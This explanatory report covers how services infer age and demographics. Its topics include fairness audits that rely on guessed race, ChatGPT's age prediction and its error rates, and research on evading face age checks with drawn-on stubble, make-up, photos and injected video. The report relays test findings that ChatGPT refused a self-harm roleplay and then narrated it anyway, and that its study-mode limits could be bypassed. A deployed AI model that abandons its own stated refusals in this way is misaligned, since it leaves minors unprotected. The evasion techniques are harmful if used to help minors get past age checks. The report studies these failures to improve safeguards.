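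Chen and colleagues give an example in which the measured gap is much larger than the true one. Two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each. In the rich one, 70 residents belong to the advantaged group and everyone gets a loan. In the poor one, 30 belong to that group and nobody gets a loan. The true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points. The formula for independent errors would predict 16. Address determines both the label and the loan, so the mislabelled people are those whose outcomes are unusual for their group.

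They then used neighbourhood to guess applicants' race in about 17 million real mortgage applications that also recorded race. Assigning each applicant to one group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. As they raised the probability required for a label from 50% to 90%, the overstatement tended to grow, and the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%. Counting each applicant partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities, understated the gaps. An auditor could therefore get a larger or smaller disparity from the same applications by changing the method.

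Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average premium for a standard driver of that age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the groups were based on reported race, and $3.42 higher when they were based on guessed race. Mislabelling voters at random would have shrunk the gap to about $1.71. It probably grew instead because postal area affects both the premium and the guess. A White voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black and also has that area's premium. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

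A face-based audit of an age estimator could go wrong in the same way if the same poor photograph causes errors in both the age estimator and the model that guesses sex or race.

### Fairness corrections learned from wrong labels

Wrong labels also affect a company that uses them to correct its detector. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when a company applies the method of Hardt and colleagues after learning the correction from such labels. They prove that the correction never increases the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold:

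- Among people with the same true group and true outcome, labelling errors are independent of the detector's decision.
- For each true outcome, the mislabelling rates of the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet. With 20% of each group mislabelled, the two error rates add up to only 40%. The correction still helps because random labelling errors make the gap look smaller without reversing it. In the earlier example, if the groups were of equal size, Group Y's ages would appear to be overestimated by 1.2 years more than Group X's, when the true difference is 2 years, so the correction would be in the right direction but too small.

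The first condition is harder to satisfy, and when it isn't met, the correction can make a detector less fair. In one test on census data, Awasthi and colleagues changed group labels only for people whose outcomes the classifier had predicted wrongly. Even a moderate number of changes made the gap much larger.

They also tried the method with a gender detector that used personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. The task was to predict which of 1,885 people had used various drugs. For amphetamines, the gap between men and women fell from 8.5 points to 7.6 among users, and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 points to 7.3, a rise they attribute to the small sample.

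A more serious limitation for age checks is that the proof assumes the company knows each person's true group when it applies the correction. The proof allows wrong labels only while the company is working the correction out. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a service that guesses race from a selfie, because that service has wrong labels at both stages.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, remove this limitation. They use the known rates of mislabelling to work backwards from the observed groups to the true ones, and train a new classifier to be fair to the true groups. In their basic setup the classifier doesn't take group as an input, so nobody has to guess a user's race during the check. The method handles more than two groups, and they prove that, with high probability, the classifier's accuracy is close to the best possible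 and its fairness is close to the required level.

The step backwards is simple in the example of 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys. Random mislabelling left 84 passes among labelled girls and 36 among labelled boys. If G girls and B boys really passed, then

0.8 × G + 0.2 × B = 84

0.2 × G + 0.8 × B = 36

so G is 100 and B is 20, which are the true numbers. But if the auditor wrongly believes that the labels are 70% accurate, the same equations give 120 girls and no boys, and the estimated gap rises from 8 points to 12.

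Celis and colleagues assume that the mislabelling rates are known, that they depend only on a person's true group, and that each group gets the right label more than half the time. BISG failed the last assumption for North Carolina voters of other races, labelling only 13% of them correctly. Celis and colleagues also assume that the outcome they are equalizing isn't too rare in any group. They say this isn't strictly necessary but affects how well the method works. It may matter a lot for age checks. If a group makes up 5% of users, 10% of its members are minors and the system misses 2% of those minors, then only one user in 10,000 is a missed minor from that group.

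### Testing the corrections against each other

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, for tasks such as predicting who has a job. They flipped between 10% and 90% of the sex labels at random and measured fairness with the true labels. Three of the classifiers were designed to tolerate wrong labels, and two of those were among the least accurate on every dataset. Only one of the four classifiers that did consistently well was designed for wrong labels. Two others were ordinary fairness methods, and the fourth used no sex labels.

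ARL, the classifier without sex labels, finds the kinds of cases it often gets wrong and gives them more weight in training. On three of the four datasets, it was about as fair as methods that used sex labels. This is encouraging for age estimation, where a company could give more weight to the faces its model often gets wrong without first sorting them by race. The company would still need some reliable race labels to check whether this had made the estimates fairer.

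The comparison leaves out Celis and colleagues' method, whose code didn't support the fairness measure used. Random flipping is also the easy case, because it makes labelling errors independent of the outcome.

The fairness measure averages the gaps in two rates, so a positive gap can cancel a negative one. At a threshold of 25, the invented group whose estimates have a standard deviation of 5 years is worse off than Group X in both ways, because its 17-year-olds pass 3.2 percentage points more often and its 30-year-olds pass 5.3 points less often. Yet the measure gives a gap of only about 1 point. A classifier that scores near zero may therefore still misjudge more of one group's minors and more of its adults.

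### Auditing advertisements with guessed race

Outside auditors often have even less data, because platforms give them only totals. Imana and colleagues studied audits that run two advertisements for the same audience at the same time and compare who sees each. If the platform shows a job advertisement to fewer Black users than a neutral advertisement, its algorithm is the likely cause, since other influences affect both advertisements equally.

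They prove that guessing race always makes this difference look smaller and never creates one where none exists. Their correction uses known mislabelling rates to estimate how strongly the algorithm favours one group. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, an uncorrected audit missed the bias when the platform showed the advertisement to Black users between about 8% and 26% less often than it should have. The corrected audit detected it throughout that range. Larger audiences made the correction less necessary.

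The proof assumes that the algorithm responds to users' true race. If the algorithm instead responded to where they live, its decisions could be linked to BISG's errors, as premiums were in North Carolina, and the audit might overstate the bias.

The correction may also make false findings of bias more likely. It enlarges both the measured difference and its random error, but the significance test doesn't account for the larger error. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variation to future work. Until someone tests the method on real advertisements, a corrected result just past the threshold for significance is weak evidence of discrimination.

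### Getting labels without guessing

Xin and colleagues recommend treating audits based on guessed race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They point to a UK government proposal in which a trusted third party holds people's demographic data and runs the comparison without showing it to the company.

Age estimators are easier to audit than lenders, because the test doesn't have to use the service's own customers. A company can recruit volunteers who prove their age and state their own race and sex, then measure each group's errors directly. NIST did something similar with recorded sex and region of birth. If the test finds a gap between groups, the company can retrain the estimator and test it again, without labelling the service's users by race or sex. The volunteers would have to resemble those users in age, appearance and camera quality, or the measured gap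 might differ from the one users face.

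## Predicting age from writing and account activity

Testing software that predicts age from account activity requires weeks of a volunteer's real use, whereas a photo takes a minute to collect. Few people outside the companies have such activity records, and age inference has no public test comparable to NIST's test of age estimation from photos. Outsiders know about ChatGPT's system mainly from OpenAI's own pages, one error rate that reached the press, and a week of testing by an advocacy group.

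### How weak signals add up

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use the general topics a user talks about, as well as the account's age, the hours it is active and the other signals named in January 2026. TechRadar reports that the system also occasionally analyses language.

No single signal is decisive, because adults can show the same signals as minors. A teacher may ask about homework, and a bus driver may be offline during school hours. A detector therefore has to combine signals. The simplest method starts with the odds that a random user is a minor and multiplies them by a ratio for each signal, which is how often minors show the signal divided by how often adults do. The table follows one account on a service where 10% of users are minors, using invented ratios.

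| Signal | Ratio | Chance that the owner is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% |
| Asks about homework | 4 | 31% |
| Offline during school hours | 2 | 47% |
| Gave an adult birth date | 0.4 | 26% |

The last ratio assumes that all adults and 40% of minors gave an adult birth date. Giving an adult birth date lowers the estimated probability that this account belongs to a minor from nearly one in two to about one in four. A service with a 10% threshold would still restrict the account, but one with a 30% threshold would give a teenager who lied the adult version.

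Most modern detectors learn from data how much weight to give each clue, and can allow for clues that overlap. They also benefit from a longer history. Someone who is offline on one school day may be travelling, but someone who is offline on 40 school days and active through the holidays is probably a pupil (or a teacher). This is a good reason to rescore accounts over time, as OpenAI does.

### Where the labels come from

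A detector learns how much weight to give each signal from accounts whose owners' ages are known. The most plentiful source of ages is the birth dates users enter, but teenagers who want the adult version have a reason to enter a false one. If 40,000 of the 100,000 minors on a service with a million accounts entered adult birth dates, the training data would label them as adults.

If teenagers who lie about their age otherwise behave like those who don't, the detector still ranks accounts correctly, but its scores are too low. Only 60% of minors have the right label, so each account gets 60% of the score it should. An account with a 15% chance of belonging to a minor scores 9%, which is below a 10% threshold. A company that knew what share of minors lie could correct this by dividing every score by 0.6.

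The teenagers who lie about their age probably differ from those who don't, though. If most who lie are 16 or 17, the detector learns to classify the habits of 17-year-olds as adult, and no single correction can undo that.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar mismatch in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They trained two models on computer-generated Chinese dialogues that made the speaker's age or stage of life explicit, then tested them on dialogues that only implied it. The models missed 36% and 47% of the minors. A general-purpose model without this training missed only 12%. The mismatch may have made the first two less accurate, although they may also be weaker models. A detector trained on the writing of teenagers who are open about their age could likewise miss those who hide it.

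False birth dates also make a detector look more accurate than it is in testing. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the 60,000 honest minors and 50% of the 40,000 who lied. Measured against stated ages, it misses 5% of minors, but it actually misses 23%. The test also counts the 20,000 liars the detector caught as wrongly restricted adults, so an engineer who trusted the results might adjust the detector to catch fewer of them.

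Verified ages are more reliable, but they come from people who appeal, most of whom are adults the detector flagged as minors. When an adult appeals through Persona, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate. These ages could be very useful for training the detector to avoid false alarms. They would help little with missed minors, because a teenager who already has the adult version has no reason to appeal.

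OpenAI's January announcement says that deploying the system helps the company learn which signals improve accuracy, but not where the age labels come from. The labels are unlikely to be stated ages alone, because the detector receives the stated age as an input and could match such labels perfectly by repeating it.

Zhang and colleagues used computer-generated users, which avoids the problem of people lying about their age. They labeled about half of their dialogues by source material, assigning conversations based on school textbooks to minors and those based on adult courses or exams to adults. These labels are consistent, but training on them teaches a detector to recognize a language model's imitation of teenagers, which may differ from real teenagers' writing.

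### The 12% figure

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026), the teen version goes to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone the system estimates to be under 18. Teenagers who give their true age get the teen version regardless of the estimate, so the estimate matters for those who give an adult age.

This makes the 12% missed-minor rate from the earlier examples hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported the rate in March 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarizes that report, dates it only to "one point". If 40% of minors gave an adult age (an invented share) and the 12% covers all minors, the detector missed 30% of those who gave an adult age. If the 12% covers only those who gave an adult age, 4.8% of all minors ended up in the adult version.

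OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. New York's proposed caps give a rough idea of a stricter standard, though they might not apply to a chatbot. If minors on a service were spread evenly from 13 to 17, a system that just met the caps would miss at most 5.8% of them. Even if half were 16 and half 17, it would miss 11.5%. A 12% miss rate across all minors would be too high to meet the caps in either case.

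The figure came out while OpenAI was preparing an adult mode that would allow erotic text chats. It had planned to launch the mode in the first quarter of 2026. In January, its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously objected, partly because minors would find ways to access it. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to work on higher priorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that internal concerns and technical challenges also contributed to the decision.

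Summaries of the Journal's report disagree about the length of the delay. The Decoder called it indefinite, while Futurism wrote that OpenAI was aiming for a launch in about a month. Age detection errors were a good reason to wait, since every minor mistaken for an adult would have had access to erotica, but neither account shows that they were the main reason.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

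The most important missing figure is the share of adults wrongly restricted, because the missed-minor rate means little without it. The general-purpose model in the test by Zhang and colleagues also missed 12% of minors, and it wrongly flagged about 18% of adults. Many of those adults were chosen to be hard cases, so ChatGPT's rate could be far lower. But ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, roughly 100 million of them minors, so each percentage point would mean about nine million wrongly restricted adults.

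OpenAI also hasn't published its threshold, how it established the true ages behind any error rate, or separate rates for 13- and 17-year-olds. The August announcement didn't update the 12% figure, but it introduced new evaluations of how OpenAI's models respond to minors on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. These could show whether the teen version works once it is on, but not how many teenagers get it.

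Adults' complaints give some idea of who is affected. TechRadar suggests that the system may misclassify adults who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects that interest teenagers. Long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could be among them. One Reddit user called the system a "Great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Adults who cancel or put up with the restrictions don't appear in the appeal figures, so even OpenAI can't measure its error rate for adults by counting successful appeals.

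### Failing to find teenagers and failing to protect them

Common Sense Media ran the only detailed outside test of ChatGPT's age prediction so far. For a week, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, opened more than 160 new chats during and after school hours, and mentioned summer camps, school clubs and needing their parents' permission. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, added no visible safeguards and never asked for proof of age.

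OpenAI disputes that this was a failure. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company told Axios its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. Until then, the company says, users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. Running the same test for three weeks would show whether the system identifies such accounts within OpenAI's two-week limit.

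A longer test wouldn't settle whether ChatGPT should wait to act when a user repeatedly says she is 13. OpenAI has reasons not to act on a single statement, since people write fiction in the first person, make jokes and lend their phones to their children. But a claim to be 13 is more credible than a claim to be 19, because the user can lose access by making it. When the same account also asks about middle-school homework for several days, these explanations become unlikely. OpenAI accepts a stated age of 13 at sign-up without further evidence, and there seems to be little reason to give the same statement so much less weight in a chat.

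Other failures occurred on accounts registered to teenagers, where age prediction played no part. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, the share of replies naming a hotline fell by 10 percentage points for prompts that called for a crisis resource, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. ChatGPT refused to roleplay a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence. Deleting one word from a message also let teenagers leave the study mode their parents had scheduled.

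The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the failures themselves, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing and Common Sense Media did not measure how consistently its testers scored replies. OpenAI says that in its own larger data, hotlines appear more often for users under 18. Its objection about recently linked accounts doesn't explain every missing parental alert, because Common Sense Media says some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which makes bias against the company less likely.

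Common Sense Media found no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Predicting teenagers' ages more precisely would therefore change nothing for these users unless OpenAI also wrote different rules for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

### Guessing age from text alone

Researchers can test language models more openly than they can test OpenAI's system, by giving them text from people of known age. The results depend heavily on how much the text reveals about the writer. Zhang and colleagues built a system around one of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and tested it on 1,665 dialogues, half of them from minors. The system missed 10% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. The adults included university students preparing for exams and young people with problems like those of teenagers.

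The system improved on the same model used alone mostly by flagging fewer adults as minors. It compares each case with similar examples and considers when the conversation took place. Without these steps, it flagged about 14% of adults. It must also support each important clue with words from the dialogue. Without that requirement, it missed 14% of minors, probably because it overlooked individually weak clues.

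People find the task difficult too. Fifty adults in their twenties read 40 of the dialogues, chosen to be hard, and were right 72.6% of the time on average. On the borderline cases they were right 54.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and they split 25 to 25 on two dialogues. If readers can't agree, the text may not contain the answer, so more computing power may not help.

Real children's words gave much worse results. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 250 American pupils aged roughly 8 to 11 from a science tutoring project. Given only transcripts of about 30 seconds of speech, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o each classified more than half of these children as over 13. With the recordings as input, the rates fell to 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively. Many voice products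 transcribe speech before passing it to a language model, which removes the sound of a child's voice.

Shorter transcripts made the children seem older. Gemini's average estimate rose from 11.3 years for 30 seconds of speech to 16.2 for six seconds. When a transcript contains few clues about age, the model may default to the age of a typical speaker, who is an adult. That would be a serious weakness in a chatbot, because a new user's first messages are often short.

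The results also depended on how the question was asked. For the six-second transcripts, the age estimates from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni averaged 22.4, yet it answered that the speaker was over 13 for only 1.2% of them. A company could therefore conclude that Nemotron was useless at recognizing these children or nearly perfect at it, depending on whether it asked for an age or a yes-or-no answer. The study included no adults, so the good yes-or-no result could simply mean that the model usually answers no.

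Both studies used models that are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but style can mislead them too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts by people of known age, chosen because the style went against the stereotype for the writer's age. It reports wrong attributions, poorly calibrated confidence and explanations that did not correct the mistakes. In ordinary writing, formality and age often go together, so a detector that treats formal prose as a sign of adulthood will do well on average but mistake 17-year-olds who write formally for adults.

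Published error rates are very hard to find for people who write in a dialect, in a second language or with a disability. It is risky to assume that simple sentences will make an adult with limited English seem younger. Gemini gave its highest age estimates for the children's shortest transcripts, which also contained the least complex language.

### Sex and ethnicity from text

Gender is much easier to infer than age when a name is available. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT models only the usernames and display names of 263 people on X. The models got gender right for 94% of them, race or ethnicity for 69% and age group for 35%. Their age estimates were off by about 10 years on average. The models also often confused Hispanic and White users, which would distort an audit based on these labels.

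The models got all three attributes right for 23% of people, almost exactly the product of the accuracy rates for each attribute. A service that needs several attributes at once can therefore get at least one wrong for most users, even if it guesses another very well.

A long history of searches or chats reveals far more about a person than their name does. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had models predict age from people's conversations, and age, gender and religion from their Google searches. The youngest age group the models could choose was 18 to 24, so the study can't show how well they would recognize a minor.

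### When the chatbot judges age itself

An age detector can run in the background and classify the whole account. A chatbot can also judge age within a conversation and adjust its next reply. These two judgements can differ. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT treated the user as a 13-year-old in its replies while her account remained an adult's. A parent who saw those replies might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

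Some services can estimate a user's age only from the conversation. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use Google's Gemini without an account, so it may have neither a birth date nor a history. The chatbot then has to determine whether a reference to school means the user is a pupil. A parent asking about her son's exam and a man remembering his own schooldays both use words a pupil would use. Zhang and colleagues' system has to link each clue to a speaker before counting it.

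The system also has to decide when to consider age. Guessing the age of everyone who mentions school would mean profiling many adults for no reason. In a separate test of this decision, the system recognized 72% of the requests that called for an age judgement when it used the first version of its instructions, and 86% when it used a revised version. If a minor made one of the requests it missed, even a perfect age detector would not protect them, because the system would not consider their age.

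Anthropic addresses this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers when there are explicit or implicit signs that the user is a minor, but should not assume someone is young on indirect or inconclusive evidence. This protects adults who write about school, but it sets no numerical threshold, so the model has to judge when an implicit sign is conclusive enough. The human readers disagreed on these same cases.

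According to Koh, Anthropic also routinely analyses users' activity to find those under 18 and disables their accounts. An adult mistaken for a minor in a conversation may miss out on one franker answer, but she loses the whole service if her account is disabled. By the formula given earlier, the company should require stronger evidence to close an account than to soften a reply.

If a system judges age anew in each conversation, a child also gets many chances to pass as older. Stewart and colleagues questioned Gemini 27 times about each of 28 children aged 5 to 10, using recordings with different background noise. Only 6.1% of its answers judged a child to be over 13, but 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the errors had been independent, about 82% would have. The lower figure suggests that some children were consistently harder to misjudge, but not by enough to make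 retries safe.

If a product treated a speaker as over 13 only when the model both answered yes to that question and gave an age of at least 13, the error rate for recordings fell below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. In one of those tests, 23.6% of children still passed at least once with Nemotron. Stricter rules like this one probably also reject more people who really are over 13, but a study of young children can't measure that.

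The software around a model can also fail. In Stewart and colleagues' first round of tests, a faulty library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini. The model gave no error message and estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4. It also described mature adult voices. The researchers spent months looking for an explanation in the recordings before they found the fault. A company that monitored only whether its age detector returned a well-formed answer would have missed the problem.

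## Tests of deliberate evasion

None of the children in those recordings was trying to sound older, and few people in NIST's photographs had any reason to look older. A teenager facing an age check often does, and she can decide how she looks and what the camera sees. Suppose software misses a share m of minors who make no effort to fool it. If a share e of the others then try to evade it, and a share f of those succeed, the real missed-minor rate is

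m + (1 − m) × e × f

If a system misses 5% of the people it should detect when they cooperate, and 30% of the rest try to evade it and 20% of those succeed, the overall miss rate is 10.7%, more than double the rate measured on cooperative people. Repeated attempts would let more people succeed and raise the miss rate further.

It is hard to estimate what share of children try to fool age-check cameras. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* cites a report by Internet Matters in which 32% of UK children had bypassed an age check and 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass. But the 32% includes children who entered a false birthday, so it doesn't show how many would try to fool a camera. Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, report that the 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 in their focus groups described age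 checks as easy to get round, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate.

### Disguise, substitution and avoidance

A minor can change her appearance so that the software overestimates her age from her own live face. She can put something or someone else in front of the camera, such as a photograph or an older friend. Or she can avoid the check, for example by using an account that an adult has already verified.

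These tactics call for different defences. A better age estimator won't stop someone from using a photograph of a 40-year-old, because 40 is the correct estimate. A liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present, may catch the photograph but not the older friend. It won't catch make-up either, because someone who wears make-up to look older is still presenting a live face, as Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, explained at a workshop covered by Biometric Update.

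### Drawn-on stubble and lipstick

In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos measured how far simple changes in appearance can mislead age estimators. They digitally added beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick to photographs of children from three public collections. The additions were deliberately crude, to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. Seven openly available models estimated each child's age before and after the changes, with an age limit of 13.

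Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly detected minors who pass after the change:

flip rate = minors detected before the change who pass after it / all minors detected before the change

The table averages each model's results over the three collections. The first three models were built to analyse faces, the next two are image-and-text models adapted to predict age groups, and the last two are general-purpose models that were simply asked for the person's age.

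| Model | MAE, unaltered photographs | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
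| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average | | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

MiVOLO had the worst single result. On one collection of photographs, 61.4% of the children it had detected passed as adults once stubble was added. MiVOLO normally uses the body as well as the face, but these photographs showed only faces, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

A company that chooses between age estimators by their average error on unaltered photographs can miss large differences in how well they resist evasion. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same average error, but adding stubble led ViT-Age to reclassify 23.3% of detected minors as adults, compared with 3.0% for LLaVA-1.6. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training data or design may explain its robustness, but they tested neither explanation.

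Across all models and collections, stubble raised the missed-minor rate from 12.1% to 28.8%. The moustache made the models miss 2.5% of the minors they had detected without it, but the overall rate barely changed because they also detected about as many minors they had previously missed. A real minor who already passes as an adult has no reason to draw a moustache, so the flip rate, meaning the share of detected minors who become missed, measures evasion better than the change in the overall rate.

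More realistic changes usually worked better. When Sarridis and colleagues used an image generator instead of crude overlays, beards caused 36.3% of detected minors to be classified as adults, and moustaches 15.7%. Lipstick was the exception, at 8.8%, slightly below the result for its crude overlay. Few 12-year-olds could give themselves such a convincing beard, so the crude overlays are probably the better guide to physical disguise.

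Even the crude version was digital. Nobody wore the make-up or moved in front of a camera, and there was no liveness check to pass. The study used models that anyone can download, not the commercial products that NIST tests. The children were aged 6 to 12 in one collection and 3 to 9 in another, well below the ages that matter for most laws. The results therefore don't show how many 17-year-olds would pass a commercial check with a threshold of 25. The study does cite a press report of a child who fooled a real age check with a fake moustache, but a single case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

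### Who gains most from a disguise

The effect also varied by race and sex. In the one collection broken down this way, stubble flipped the classification of 24.0% of Indian children and 23.7% of Black children, compared with 17.7% of White and 13.9% of East Asian children. Lipstick flipped the classification of 11.4% of Black children and 6.1% of East Asian children.

Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes. The gap was clearest for eye make-up (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%). The moustache gap was 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to interpret without margins of error, and the study gives none for these groups. If commercial estimators behave similarly, disguise could widen the gaps that NIST found between groups of cooperative people.

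### Training a model to resist

Sarridis and colleagues then tried to improve detection without changing the models themselves. They trained a small classifier on each model's internal representation of a face, using a training set that included some altered photographs of children. When the number of altered photographs was 1% of the number of children's photographs, the classifier built on MiVOLO detected 59.2% of minors under the alteration it handled worst with ordinary training, and 93.0% with a method called BPA. BPA sorts faces into clusters without labels for make-up or stubble, and reweights them so that the classifier learns from cases that contradict its shortcuts.

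BPA was the best of five training methods for all seven models at this 1% level and cut MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble from 34.3% to 3.7%. Adding more altered photographs also helped. At the 10% level, ordinary training raised MiVOLO's worst result to 81.4%.

These are large gains for little work, but the test conditions favoured the repair. The test used the same four drawings the classifier had trained on, so a child with a different disguise might still get through. More seriously, the test photographs showed only minors, so a classifier that called everybody a minor would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how many adults the repaired models would turn away.

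### Liveness checks

Active liveness checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the picture. Both kinds can miss an attack or reject a genuine user. Testers call the rate of missed attacks APCER and the rate of rejected genuine users BPCER.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 passive algorithms. Each algorithm was allowed to reject no more than 1% of genuine images. Under that limit, four algorithms caught every printed photograph and every face shown on a screen in a set of images where the frame and the attacker's hands were usually visible. When NIST zoomed in so that neither was visible, every algorithm did worse, and the best missed 0.5%. Against another type of attack, which NIST kept secret, the best algorithm missed 13%, and reducing that to 1% would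 have meant rejecting at least 20% of genuine images. Combining the scores of four strong algorithms beat the best single one on every type of impersonation, so they can't all have made the same mistakes.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested complete systems on volunteers with phones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round, four systems stopped every attack, while another missed 88% of those using screens and printouts, against a median miss rate of 2%. The 2025 round covered 18 systems and 645 volunteers. The table shows three of the strongest systems, with figures from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

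| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | 6% |

Most of the other systems did much worse. Paravision (2026) reports that the next-best passive system missed about 14% of attacks, eight times the rate of Paravision's own system, and that some active systems made more errors with older users. The department was testing identity checks, not age checks, but both need to establish that a live person is present.

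Because results vary this much, requiring "a liveness check" guarantees little, though having none is clearly worse. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* found that a pornography company's photo-upload check was not "highly effective" because it lacked liveness detection, so a child could submit an adult's picture. Ofcom (2025) fined the company £1 million.

A liveness check can also fail if the picture never came from the camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds video, possibly of a synthetic face, straight into the software. NIST left these attacks out of its test. Yoti argues in Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance* that providers must secure the source of the image because fakes are becoming harder to recognize by sight. Yoti sells age checks, so it has an interest in the argument, but tests of commercial systems support it.

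### Tests of commercial age checks

In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) examined 154 popular pornography sites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK, and tried to fool the age checks that companies run for them. Ten of the 15 companies estimated age from a selfie, and all ten accepted at least one fake or altered input. Five accepted such input when it was shown to the camera. When it replaced the camera's picture, nine accepted it in one set-up and seven in another.

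The researchers tried several kinds of image, up to three times each, and counted a provider as beaten if any attempt worked, so "nine of ten" is the share of providers beaten at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. They used images of adults, so the results show that the checks accepted something other than an unaltered live face, but not how many minors would pass. Some attacks took technical skill that the researchers think is more likely in adults or in people who sell verified accounts. Those sellers could, however, package a working attack for others.

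Vendors' accounts are more reassuring. Yoti's Robin Tombs points out in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* that a widely used certification requires liveness software to stop every photo attack in the test. Lavermicocca and colleagues anonymized the providers, so readers can't tell whether the five that accepted material shown to the camera had this certification.

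Document checks did somewhat better, but four of the eight providers that offered them accepted an obviously fake identity document, which undermines the high assurance that verification is supposed to give. Credit-card checks rejected an invented card number, but the researchers did not test more convincing fakes.

Many users wouldn't need to fool any of these checks. Only one of the 154 sites appeared to detect VPNs, which make a user seem to be in another country, and two more checked everyone regardless of location. Of the 15 sites where the researchers could test account sharing, 13 let two devices stream from one verified account at once. A minor could often choose another site, since only 69 of the 154 had any age check for visitors from the UK, and only four had one for visitors from Italy.

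Lavermicocca and colleagues conclude that the checks are mostly "compliance theater". Their tests don't quite establish this, because a check that a skilled adult can beat may still stop a curious 11-year-old. They respond that a system that collects faces and documents from every adult must stop more than the least determined children to justify the risk to privacy. That standard is reasonable, but we can't tell whether the checks meet it without knowing how many children they stop, which the study didn't measure.

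### Evading detectors that read text

The text experiments in the previous section are relevant to evasion but didn't test it directly, because none of the texts came from someone trying to deceive a detector. Some models missed many minors whose dialogues only hinted at their age, which suggests that models could also miss teenagers who stopped mentioning school. An unexpected style misled other models. Someone deliberately trying to evade detection might succeed more often than these results suggest, or might overdo the disguise.

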